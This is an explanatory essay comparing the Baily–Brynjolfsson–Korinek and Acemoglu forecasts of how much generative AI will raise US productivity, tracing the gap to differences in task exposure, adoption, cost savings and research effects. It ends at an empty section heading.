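# How much will AI raise productivity? Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek compared with Acemoglu

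## The two forecasts and the formula they share

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code on request. Since 2023 economists have been trying to estimate how much it will add to productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and equipment. Their forecasts for a single decade range from under 1% to a doubling of output or more. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, suggested that AI could raise US productivity by 18% over a decade or two and also speed up growth. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, found a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Both use the same formula, which multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the size of the gain there. Most of the difference between their results comes from the numbers they put into the formula, but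 some arises because they measure different kinds of productivity.

Martin Neil Baily chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and has measured how AI affects the output of call-centre staff. Anton Korinek, a former nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, writes about how growth would change if AI could do everything people can. Daron Acemoglu is a professor at MIT and won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on institutions and prosperity.

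### Productivity and Hulten's theorem

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. RAND, an American research organisation, divides labour productivity growth into three parts: a better-skilled workforce, more capital (machines, buildings, software) for each worker, and a remainder that economists call total factor productivity, or TFP. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes TFP as a productivity measure with capital as well as labour in the denominator.

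Suppose that in one year hours worked rise by 1%, the capital stock by 3% and output by 3%, and that labour earns 60% of national income and capital 40%. Weighted by these shares, the extra labour and capital raise output by 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour, rises by 2%, which is 0.8 points more than TFP growth because people have more equipment to work with.

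According to Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a productivity gain in one part of an efficient economy raises total productivity by that gain times the part's share of output. For example, if road haulage makes up 5% of output and becomes 20% more productive, the economy as a whole becomes 1% more productive (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01).

Cheap haulage also lets every other firm rearrange its business, but Acemoglu explains why this adds little to total output. In a competitive economy, firms have already put workers and machines where they are worth most, so the last worker adds about the same value in any job, and moving a few people between jobs barely changes total output. That leaves only the direct gain, weighted by its share. The argument strictly holds only for small improvements. It also assumes a fixed capital stock, which is why the result is a gain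 in TFP.

### "Machines of Mind"

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek published their Brookings essay on 10 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. They describe two channels, a level effect and a growth effect.

A level effect is a one-time rise in productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. Here it comes from people doing their present work more efficiently. If generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive on average, and cognitive work makes up about 60% of value added (measured by the wages paid for it), Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. Baily and colleagues assumed the 30% figure with some early studies of programmers, writers and call-centre staff in mind, but did not calculate it from them. The theorem is exact only for small improvements, so the 18% is an approximation. If each kind of work keeps its share of total spending,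 the exact answer is 1.3 to the power 0.6, which is a gain of 17%.

A growth effect is a rise in the rate at which productivity grows, and it compounds every year. Cognitive workers also invent things, and managers spread inventions through the economy. If AI makes the people behind productivity growth 20% better at producing it, a growth rate of 2% becomes 2.4%. Nobody would notice the extra 0.4 points in a single year, because booms and recessions change growth by much more. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that the economy would be 5% larger after a decade, though compounding 2.4% against 2% gives 4%. They consider this the more important channel in the long run because it never stops, but whether it is plausible is a separate question.

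The essay's best-known chart draws three lines over twenty years:

- The baseline follows the Congressional Budget Office, the US legislature's budget forecaster, with productivity growth of 1.5% a year. That compounds to about 35% over the period (the essay has 33%).
- "Level" adds the 18%, spread over the first ten years, and then goes back to 1.5% growth. Productivity ends up about 59% above its starting point.
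- "Level+Growth" adds one more percentage point of growth every year on top of that, for what the authors call a near doubling after twenty years. The compounding gives 93%.

After ten years, "Level" is 18% above the baseline and "Level+Growth" is about 30% above it. The 30% assumes that the extra point of growth starts at once. It must start then, because a start in year eleven would bring the twenty-year total to only 75%, which is too low to describe as nearly double. "Level" implies labour productivity growth of about 3.2% a year for a decade, and "Level+Growth" implies 4.2%. US labour productivity grew by a little over 3% a year between the Second World War and the early 1970s.

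The chart does not quite match the text. It adds a full point to growth, while the text's example adds 0.4 points, and the difference is not explained. On a baseline of 1.5%, making innovators 20% more productive would add only 0.3 points. Adding a full point would require making them about two-thirds more productive. If the chart used the text's 0.4 points, the ten-year gain would be about 23% instead of 30%. The chart also has the full 18% arriving by year ten, while the text spreads it over "a decade or two". If it took twenty years, the economy would be only about 9% ahead of the baseline after ten.

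Baily and colleagues call their figures "illustrative numbers" and the chart schematic, and they say great uncertainty remains. The 18% is a worked example that people have since quoted as a forecast.

Baily and colleagues did, however, back one real forecast. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, had estimated that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, and lift productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points over a ten-year period. They wrote that the 7% "strikes us as being reasonable". That figure covers the whole world, while their own 18% is for the United States. Bloomberg News, in *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*, reported the 1.5 points as a yearly addition to US labour productivity growth, which comes to about 16% over ten years, close to the essay's 18%.

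### Acemoglu's calculation

Goldman's forecast, which "Machines of Mind" endorsed, also connects the two papers, because it is one of those that Acemoglu set out to test. He names two others. The consultancy McKinsey expected AI and other automation to add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to growth in advanced economies. Korinek, who co-wrote the essay, later published a 2024 paper with Suh on the transition to human-level AI. By Acemoglu's account, GDP grows by 100% in ten years in that paper's baseline and by 300% in a more aggressive scenario. Acemoglu does not name "Machines of Mind" as a target or include it in his references, so the contrast between the essay and his paper is one that readers have drawn.

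Acemoglu applies Hulten's theorem to tasks, the separate pieces of work that make up a job. He needs to know what share of GDP consists of tasks that AI will change within ten years, and how much cheaper those tasks become. He builds each number from two others, which he takes from other people's research:

- Task exposure × adoption share: AI could in principle do or speed up 20% of US work, weighted by wages, and firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of that within ten years. 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP.
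- Labour cost saving × labour's share of costs: AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of the cost. 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4% overall.
- Share of GDP × overall cost saving: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66% after ten years.

The formula multiplies by labour's share because wages are only part of a firm's costs. A firm that halves its wage bill but still pays for its building and machines cuts its total costs by less than half.

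Acemoglu regards even 0.66% as an upper bound and lowers it. The experiments behind the 27% all used tasks that he considers easy for AI to learn, because anyone can check the outcome and there is a simple link between what one does and how it turns out. His example is boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder, because the right answer depends on the patient's history and often nobody ever learns whether the diagnosis was correct. He classifies about 73% of the exposed tasks as easy. For the rest he assumes a labour cost saving of 7%, about a quarter of the original figure, and says this is a guess. The easy tasks (3.3% of GDP) keep their overall cost saving of 14.4%, the hard ones (1.3% of GDP) get 3.7%, and the total drops to 0.53%. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he said that half a percent in ten years was better than zero, but disappointing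 next to what the industry had promised.

GDP rises by more than TFP because better technology raises the return on capital, which leads firms to invest more. GDP growth equals TFP growth plus capital's share of income times the growth of the capital stock. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share. With a share of 0.43, this multiplies the TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% by 1.75, giving GDP gains of 0.93% and 1.16%. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 0.90% in one place.) Acemoglu also considers a bigger investment boom, modelled on how firms responded to earlier automation, and gets GDP gains of 1.4% with the hard tasks counted separately and 1.56% without. He adds that people would not be better off by the full amount of these larger gains, because the extra investment comes out of what they could have consumed.

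Figures of 0.71% and 0.55% also circulate under Acemoglu's name. They come from an April 2024 draft, and the published paper has 0.66% and 0.53% instead. Marginal Revolution's widely read blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted the draft figures that month. The difference comes from labour's share of costs. With a share of 57%, close to the average for the whole economy, the same multiplication gives 0.71%. The published version uses 53.5% because exposed tasks tend to be in industries where labour's share is slightly smaller. Acemoglu was already using 0.66% by August 2024, in a commentary for Fortune (2024), and the final paper appeared in volume 40 of *Economic Policy* in 2025.

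The older figures are still in use, probably because the draft got most of the early attention and later writers copied from it or from each other. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the 57%, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, gives 0.55%. The difference doesn't change the argument, but the published figures are the ones to use.

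### On one footing

Baily and colleagues define productivity as output per hour worked, so their 18% is a gain in labour productivity. The closer match on Acemoglu's side is his 1.16% rise in GDP, which is also a rise in output per worker because his model holds the amount of labour fixed. The ratio between these two figures is about 15 to one. People often compare the 18% with Acemoglu's 0.66% instead, but that figure is for TFP, and the resulting ratio of 27 to one overstates the gap. Dividing 18% by 1.75 converts it to a TFP gain of roughly 10%, which is again about 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

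The choice of figure is not certain. The essay does not say how capital responds, and Hulten's theorem taken strictly yields TFP, so one could argue for the 27. But the essay's own definition supports the smaller number.

| Forecast | Measure | Gain over the no-AI baseline after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| "Level" | US labour productivity | 18% |
| "Level+Growth" | US labour productivity | about 30% |
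| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | about 16% |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP | 7% |
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.53% to 0.66% |
| Acemoglu | US GDP | 0.93% to 1.16%, at most about 1.56% |

All of these are ten-year totals. Economists usually quote productivity growth by the year, so readers could easily mistake 0.66% for a yearly rate, which would be large. Marginal Revolution warned about this in April 2024, noting that the draft's 0.71% meant about 0.07% a year. The blogger thought 0.71 points every year would have been a plausible forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts the GDP forecasts to annual rates. Goldman's 7% becomes 0.68% a year, and the middle of Acemoglu's range becomes 0.12%. On the same basis, "Level" is about 1.7% a year.

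Acemoglu leaves faster science and new kinds of work out of his ten-year calculation, so the line to compare with his forecast is "Level", not "Level+Growth". The two forecasts assume similar gains where AI is used. The essay assumes AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and Acemoglu assumes it cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%, a figure he takes partly from Brynjolfsson's own call-centre study. They differ on how much of the economy gets that gain within the decade, which is 60% in the essay and 4.6% in the paper.

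## Task exposure, adoption and cost savings: where the gap arises

The essay's 18% is 27 times Acemoglu's 0.66%, and the inputs to the formula account for all of it:

| Input | Baily and colleagues | Acemoglu | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task exposure | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Adoption share | 100% | 23% | 4.3 |
| Gain on each task | 30% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Labour's share of costs | not applied | 53.5% | 1.9 |
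| Result | 18% | 0.66% | 27 |

Multiplying the gain on each task by labour's share gives the overall cost saving, which is 30% in the essay and 14.4% in the paper. Almost all of that difference comes from the labour share, whose effect nearly disappears when the two forecasts are compared on labour productivity. When capital grows in step with output, Acemoglu's gain in output per worker is 1.75 times his TFP gain, which roughly offsets multiplying by the labour share of 0.535. The remaining gap in labour productivity is 15-fold, and exposure and adoption together account for a factor of 13.

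Baily and colleagues never state the 100% adoption rate used here. Their 30% productivity gain is an average over all cognitive workers, so it may already include people who hardly use AI. If half of those workers used it, the users would have to become 60% more productive to produce that average. At Acemoglu's 23% adoption rate, the figure would be 130%. On this reading, some of the gap belongs in the row for task gains instead of the row for adoption, though the total stays at 27.

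The 60% figure is less reliable. Baily and colleagues describe it as a share of value added, "as measured by the wage bill attributable to cognitive tasks". But all US labour income is only about 57% of value added, so pay for cognitive work alone cannot reach 60%. If they meant 60% of wages, cognitive labour accounts for 0.60 × 0.57 = 34% of value added, and a 30% improvement raises TFP by about 10%. The 18% then still holds as a forecast of the rise in output per hour, but only after firms have bought the extra equipment that goes with higher output.

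### Which work counts as exposed

Acemoglu's 20% figure builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They used ratings from people and GPT-4 to assess how far large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could take over or speed up the tasks in each occupation. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when this would happen.

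One of their scales has five levels, based on how much of a task AI could complete at high quality: none, under half, 50–90%, 90–99%, or all of it. For convenience, they also gave the levels scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, September 2025), Arnon retraced how Acemoglu used these scores. Acemoglu read them as percentages and counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. This excluded the middle level, which had a score of exactly 0.5, even though AI could do 50–90% of the work in those tasks. He then averaged the remaining scores within each occupation and weighted the occupations by wages.

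Arnon restores the middle level at a weight of 70% and raises the weight of the next level from 75% to 95%, which gives an exposure of 40%. Adding the tasks of which AI could do less than half, at a weight of 25%, raises exposure to 48%. The correction to 40% looks right to the extent that the rule was meant to include tasks AI could mostly do. It would double Acemoglu's forecast to about 1.3%.

Baily and colleagues based their 60% on all cognitive work rather than on task ratings. They did so because they see generative AI as a general-purpose technology. The same models write, program, summarise and plan, and developers can adapt them to most other office work. They were also looking a decade or two ahead, whereas the ratings reflect how people understood language models in 2023. The drawback of their approach is that an hour a manager spends calming an angry client counts as fully as an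 hour spent drafting a memo. Their exposure figure is 3 times Acemoglu's, but 1.5 times Arnon's 40%.

### How much exposed work firms give to AI

Adoption is the largest factor, and Acemoglu's figure for it, 23%, has the weakest support. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses, such as checking products for damage, and asked whether a firm would save money by building a system that did the task as well as its staff.

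Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so automating that would save about $14,000 a year. The researchers estimate that a typical system would cost $1.77 million to engineer and $243,000 a year to maintain, so the bakery would not automate the task. Across firms of all sizes, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for visual work.

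Acemoglu applies the 23% figure from image tasks to every kind of AI, and he concedes that this step is not innocuous. The figure also reflects costs at the time of the study, not ten years later, and is based on each firm building its own system. If a single system did each task for the whole economy, automation would already be cost-effective for tasks that account for 88% of the wages. The 23% also concerns AI that replaces a worker on a task outright, whereas the 27% saving comes from experiments in which AI helped people with their work. A firm that wants its staff to draft letters with a chatbot can buy subscriptions instead of building its own system.

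Svanberg and colleagues expect language models to carry over from one setting to another better than vision systems do, but they doubt that firms will share systems quickly. Software that finds broken bones in X-rays may fail on ultrasound images, companies guard their data, and vendors may close only a fifth of their attempted sales to large businesses. Even if systems became 10% cheaper every year, less than half of visual work would be cost-effective to automate in 2042.

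In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), largely the same team let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. The share worth automating fell to 10.8% for firms building their own systems, but was 96.7% for systems shared across a narrowly defined industry. With everything else as in Acemoglu's paper, these shares would give TFP gains of 0.3% and 2.8%. Chatbots are shared systems, so for much office work the higher figure seems the better guide to what would eventually pay. It does not show how much of that work firms will have changed within ten years.

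Baily and colleagues give several reasons to expect rapid adoption. Cognitive automation is software that can be delivered over the existing internet. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, Microsoft and Google were building similar tools into their office programs, and people can give instructions in ordinary language. They also list obstacles, including regulation, fear of job losses and a lack of necessary skills in small firms.

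Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek were right about how fast people would try AI. In a survey that Arnon cites, 26.4% of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, somewhat ahead of earlier technologies at the same stage. Technologies such as computers and the internet typically reached 40% to 50% of workers by the end of their first decade. But the survey counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user, and the formula uses the share of work, not the share of workers. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that adoption was growing rapidly in mid-2026 but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. That is far from the 100% in the table, though use could still grow a lot in the coming years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative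 AI*, allow for anything from 20% to 60% by 2030.

Slow early gains also fit the productivity J-curve, a pattern Brynjolfsson helped to describe. In this pattern, a new technology lowers measured productivity or barely changes it while firms reorganise, and raises it later. Staff spend time learning the tools and redesigning their work. That time counts as a cost immediately, but the skills and procedures it produces are mostly not recorded as investment.

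Electricity is the standard example. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, recall that early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with the machines lined up along one central shaft. The large gains came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor as they liked, about thirty years after the invention. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning displaced hand-written rules, and so expect AI's gains to arrive about now. Counting from ChatGPT's release would put them in the 2050s.

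Optimists can use the J-curve to explain why weak results so far do not rule out a boom. The J-curve also supports Acemoglu's low estimate, because he forecasts only ten years ahead and most of the benefits of a slow reorganisation would come later. Baily and colleagues accept the J-curve but argue that software will shorten the wait for those benefits. The 2026 adoption figures give little indication of how long the wait will be.

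### What AI saves on a task

Three early experiments supply most of the evidence on individual tasks:

- **Customer service.** A company gradually gave call-centre staff, mostly in the Philippines, an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers' messages. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that staff with the assistant got through 14% more work per hour. The least experienced gained over 30%.
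- **Writing.** Noy and Zhang gave college-educated professionals in the US writing tasks online, and chance decided who could use ChatGPT. Those who could took 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%.
- **Programming.** Peng and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on freelance programmers writing JavaScript. Those with the assistant finished in 56% less time.

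Acemoglu averages the first two results to get 27%. He leaves out the programming experiment because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel keep all three, use the roughly 25% gain that customer service reached after a few months, and arrive at 40%. Baily and colleagues cite the customer-service and writing studies, along with a different programming report in which people coded up to twice as fast. They also cite Korinek's own estimate that language models make economists 10% to 20% more productive.

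Some of these percentages measure time saved and others measure output per hour. Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out in *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* that someone who needs 40% less time for a task gets 67% more done per hour, and a 56% saving in time means 126% more. Across seven studies, they find an average gain of 37% in the published units and 57% when all are converted to output per hour. By the same conversion, Acemoglu's 27% cut in the labour a task needs raises output per hour by 37%. This is more than the essay's 30%, so Acemoglu is the more optimistic about tasks on which people use AI.

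The essay's 30% gain has to hold over everything a cognitive worker does, but two of the three experiments timed a single assignment. The customer-service study comes closest to measuring a whole job, and its gain is the smallest. A programmer who writes code faster still has to decide what to build and check that it works. If those steps take as long as before, the whole job speeds up by less than the coding does. This is a bigger problem for the essay than for Acemoglu, whose formula includes gains only from the tasks AI changes.

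Acemoglu's further deduction for hard tasks, such as medical diagnosis, adds little to the gap. Even if AI cut costs as much on these tasks as on easy ones, his forecast would only rise from 0.53% back to 0.66%. Better AI performance on hard tasks would matter more if it led raters to count more tasks as exposed.

### The same formula with other inputs

Arnon and Aghion and Bunel both reran Acemoglu's calculation with their own readings of the evidence.

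| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task exposure | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Adoption share | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% over decades | 40% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 1.5% by 2035 | 6.8% in ten years |

Arnon starts with the same 23% share of work worth automating but lets it grow. He also spreads adoption over time, following the pattern of earlier technologies. He estimates that AI's contribution to growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that the total gain reaches nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The estimate leaves out new products and faster innovation.

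Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points to annual TFP growth, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that compares the inputs, their figures are 3 times his for task exposure, 2.2 times for adoption and 1.5 times for cost savings. A slightly larger labour share, 57%, accounts for the rest of the gap.

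They call 0.68 points a year their median, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24, but it relies on high values for cost savings and exposure. The 40% saving is the top of their own range of 27% to 40%. The 60% for exposure is near the top of a range from 18.5% to 68%, and it comes from a study that counted jobs by the abilities they require and did not weight them by GDP. Using the midpoint of each range gives 0.43 points a year.

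Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's adoption share of 50% is an improvement on a figure that holds costs at their 2023 level, but its weakness is the assumption that AI systems get cheaper as fast as computing does, by 22% a year. Data and engineers make up much of a system's cost, and Svanberg and colleagues, whose projections they used to get the 50%, expect those costs to fall less predictably.

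Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 2.9% over ten years if we use Arnon's 40% exposure and Aghion and Bunel's 50% adoption but keep Acemoglu's cost saving. That is more than four times his result, but less than a third of the essay's 18% once that figure is converted to TFP. Higher exposure and adoption alone would close the remaining gap only if AI were in profitable use on about 70% of the economy's work by the end of the ten years.

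## Faster innovation, new tasks and unmeasured output

The formula behind both forecasts counts only savings on work that people already do. AI could also speed up research, create new kinds of work, and bring benefits that don't show up in GDP. Baily and colleagues expect large gains from faster research and think official statistics will miss part of the gain. Acemoglu leaves research out of his estimate, and his discussion of new kinds of work is mostly about his concern over harmful ones.

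### Faster research

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call faster innovation the "ultimately more important" channel because it raises growth "in perpetuity". In their example, the growth rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. They add that if AI also helped to improve AI, the growth rate would keep rising.

Acemoglu sets all this aside because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu assumes away what may be the largest effect in a single sentence, in a paper presented as covering the macroeconomics of AI as a whole. Tabarrok thinks even a mild change, such as more fields making progress through heavy computing, could double productivity growth. He would have preferred a narrower title about cost savings from automation.

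The complaint about scope is fair, and Acemoglu partly concedes it. According to MIT Sloan, he writes that his estimates would change considerably only if AI affected a larger share of tasks or became better at discovering things such as new materials and drugs.

Acemoglu may well have been too pessimistic about discoveries, but his forecast is about output. A theorem adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make a product better or cheaper, which can take decades in pure mathematics.

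Medicine has a shorter route from discovery to sales. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has already tested it in patients. But trials take years, and a drug that AI finds today would probably not go on sale until after the ten years that Acemoglu's forecast covers. His forecast could therefore be right even if AI leads to a series of discoveries, as long as they add little to output by about 2034.

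### Why the effect is small by 2030 in Korinek's model

Korinek has since estimated how much AI could speed up innovation. In a September 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the stock of ideas, meaning the knowledge that makes an hour of work more productive, by only 0.61% by 2030 in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The increase is 0.20% in the middle scenario and 0.07% in the modest one. They call this finding surprising.

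It follows from how their model treats ideas:

growth of ideas = a constant × research spending ÷ (stock of ideas)^2.86

The exponent comes from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. Even without AI, research spending in the model rises by about 4.8% a year, because GDP grows by 2% and research takes a rising share of it. This increase is only enough to keep ideas growing at a steady 1.67%.

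Suppose research input jumps by 20% and stays there. Ideas at first accumulate 20% faster, but the larger stock makes the next idea harder to find, and growth drifts back to its old rate. The stock ends up 6.6% higher than it would otherwise have been (1.2 to the power 1/2.86), a level effect that builds slowly. "Machines of Mind" in effect replaces the 2.86 with zero, so growth never drifts back.

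| Time since research rose by 20% | Extra productivity if ideas get harder to find | Extra productivity if growth stays at 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 years | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| 50 years | 6.2% | 22% |
| Eventually | 6.6% | no limit |

Both columns start from growth of 2% a year. The choice of theory makes little difference after ten years but a large one after fifty.

The historical evidence supports the column where ideas get harder to find. US research spending has grown faster than the economy, so if growth followed research one for one, productivity growth should have kept rising. Baily and colleagues recount that it instead slowed in the early 1970s and recovered only for about ten years from the 1990s. A single improvement in research is therefore unlikely to raise growth permanently. AI that kept improving could, because research input would then grow faster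 every year. In the model, each extra percentage point of growth in research input eventually adds about 0.35 percentage points to the growth of ideas.

The gain in the table is 3.0% after ten years, far more than the 0.61% in the extreme scenario, even though research input rises by more than 20% in that scenario. Part of the reason is that almost all of the scenario's extra output comes after 2027, so the extra research has had only two or three years to add up. Korinek and colleagues also let AI raise research spending only as much as it raises GDP, which is 32% in the extreme scenario. If that increase lasted indefinitely, it would raise the stock of ideas by about 10%.

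Tying research to GDP looks too cautious. Korinek and colleagues reason that physical tasks still hold research back, which is truer of a biology laboratory than of mathematics or software. If AI immediately doubled the effective amount of research, the same formula, starting from 2% growth, would give about 13% more productivity after ten years and 27% eventually. The ten-year gain is slightly larger than the extra percentage point of annual growth in "Level+Growth" would produce over the same period. So the small result for 2030 depends at least as much on the assumption that AI helps researchers only a little as on the theory of ideas.

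Korinek and colleagues say their innovation effects are likely a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. In their model, new ideas make people better at everything they do but never allow AI to take over another task. They instead assume how AI will progress. In the extreme scenario, the productivity gain on each task done with AI rises from 57% in mid-2026 to 123% in 2030. Those figures already include any help AI gives in building better AI, so some of what would count as innovation in the 2023 essay appears under cheaper production.

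### Research that automates research

Korinek also co-authored a model that includes the missing feedback, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In this model, too, ideas get harder to find, but two feedback loops counteract this. Progress in one field speeds up research in others, as when better chips help programmers and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also funds more research. If the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the growth rate keeps rising.

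In their simple simulation, AI fully automates software research, and other sectors are 5% automated. Within six years the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite. That is impossible in a real economy, so the simulation is better read as a sign that growth would rise above its historical range until something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, limited it.

The same four economists express the condition in dollars in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. A dollar reinvested ten times grows to $2.59 if each dollar returns $1.10, but shrinks to 35 cents if each returns 90 cents. A small difference in how well AI does research can therefore determine whether a boom sustains itself or fades.

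The main dispute is whether AI can do all of software research, or whether people will still be needed for some part of it and so limit its speed. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but we cannot learn from their simulation whether it will.

Trammell and Korinek review what would happen if AI could do essentially all work, and they give research a smaller role than the 2023 essay did. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

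### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and three new co-authors, two of them at the Federal Reserve, compared generative AI with earlier inventions instead of modelling growth (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*). Light bulbs made work safer and easier, but productivity growth returned to its old rate once every workplace had them. The electric dynamo kept raising productivity because it let owners redesign their factories and because it kept improving. The microscope made research more efficient.

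Economists call something like the dynamo a general-purpose technology. It has to spread widely, lead to further innovations and go on improving. A journal version followed in 2026, and in it Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, go through the evidence on each point:

- **Spread.** About 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, according to the Census Bureau. Gallup found that half of US workers had used it at work by late 2025, but only 13% used it daily.
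- **Further innovations.** Their examples include ChatGPT itself, which gave ordinary people a way to use models that had previously required some programming, and agents such as Claude Code that carry out whole programming jobs.
- **Improvement.** The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A graphics chip that cost $299 in 2024 did about 50 times as much computing as a $349 chip from 2007.

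The case on improvement is the strongest of these.

The microscope was an "invention in the method of invention". Baily, Byrne and colleagues look at how AI could help with four parts of research. It can sharpen imperfect telescope images, find patterns in large bodies of text, and draft grant applications. It can also replace some experiments with simulations, which could let smaller organisations do research. They also cite broader signs that researchers are using AI. Scientists account for a far larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of employment, and they use it nearly as intensively as programmers do. The number of public companies that mention AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors rose suddenly in 2023 and has since been about 60 a quarter. US patents related to AI rose by about 50%.

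These signs are weaker than they look. The rise in patents had ended by 2019, three years before ChatGPT, although the categories closest to generative AI rose further. Counts of AI patents also measure how much AI people invent, not how much AI helps them invent other things. A company that mentions AI and research in the same sentence may have discovered nothing using AI. None of these signs measures whether researchers produce more for the same money. Baily, Byrne and colleagues also leave open whether AI saves time on writing once people have checked and edited the drafts.

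They conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" for both labels and expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, but they give no figure or date. In the 2025 version, they warn that bringing revolutionary technologies into the economy has historically been "a protracted process". In the journal version, they give the example of computing, where engineers had the transistor and the basic design of computers by the end of the 1940s but the productivity surge came some fifty years later.

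They also point out that earlier digital technology, including older forms of machine learning, already contributes to the productivity trend, and that this contribution may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace it just to keep growth at its current rate. "Machines of Mind" does not address this problem. Adding 18% to a baseline of 1.5% growth assumes that the baseline would continue without AI.

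### New tasks, good and bad

New technology also creates new tasks for people. Computers took over much routine calculation but also created the job of programmer. In earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu found that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017.

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks can do more for productivity and wages than savings on existing ones, but he leaves them out of his estimate. In an MIT article, he asks where new tasks for humans with generative AI will come from, and says he doesn't think we know yet. That justifies uncertainty about how much new tasks will contribute, but it is a weak reason to put their contribution at zero. The September 2026 model doesn't supply the missing estimate, because its new tasks move income back to workers without directly adding to output.

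He also leaves out improvements to work that machines already do because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. Tabarrok replies that electricity, machine tools and cheap steel mostly improved processes that were already mechanical, and brought some of the fastest growth in US history. The technology behind chatbots also helps train robots, steer cars and detect card fraud. The objection seems right, though nobody in the exchange estimates how large the omitted gains would be.

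The new tasks that Acemoglu discusses at length are harmful ones, such as manipulative advertising and misinformation. They can raise GDP because somebody pays for them. In his illustration, they add 2% to GDP while lowering people's welfare by 0.72%, so each extra dollar of GDP leaves people 36 cents worse off. His 0.66% estimate includes neither figure. He draws on research about social media, which some people use mainly because everyone else does, though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

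The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, objected that the paper has no empirical argument that most new AI goods would be bad. He doubted that people make pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, because their friends do and they feel trapped; they seem to enjoy it. Acemoglu's example shows that GDP can rise while people end up worse off, but not how common such products will be.

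### Gains that statistics miss

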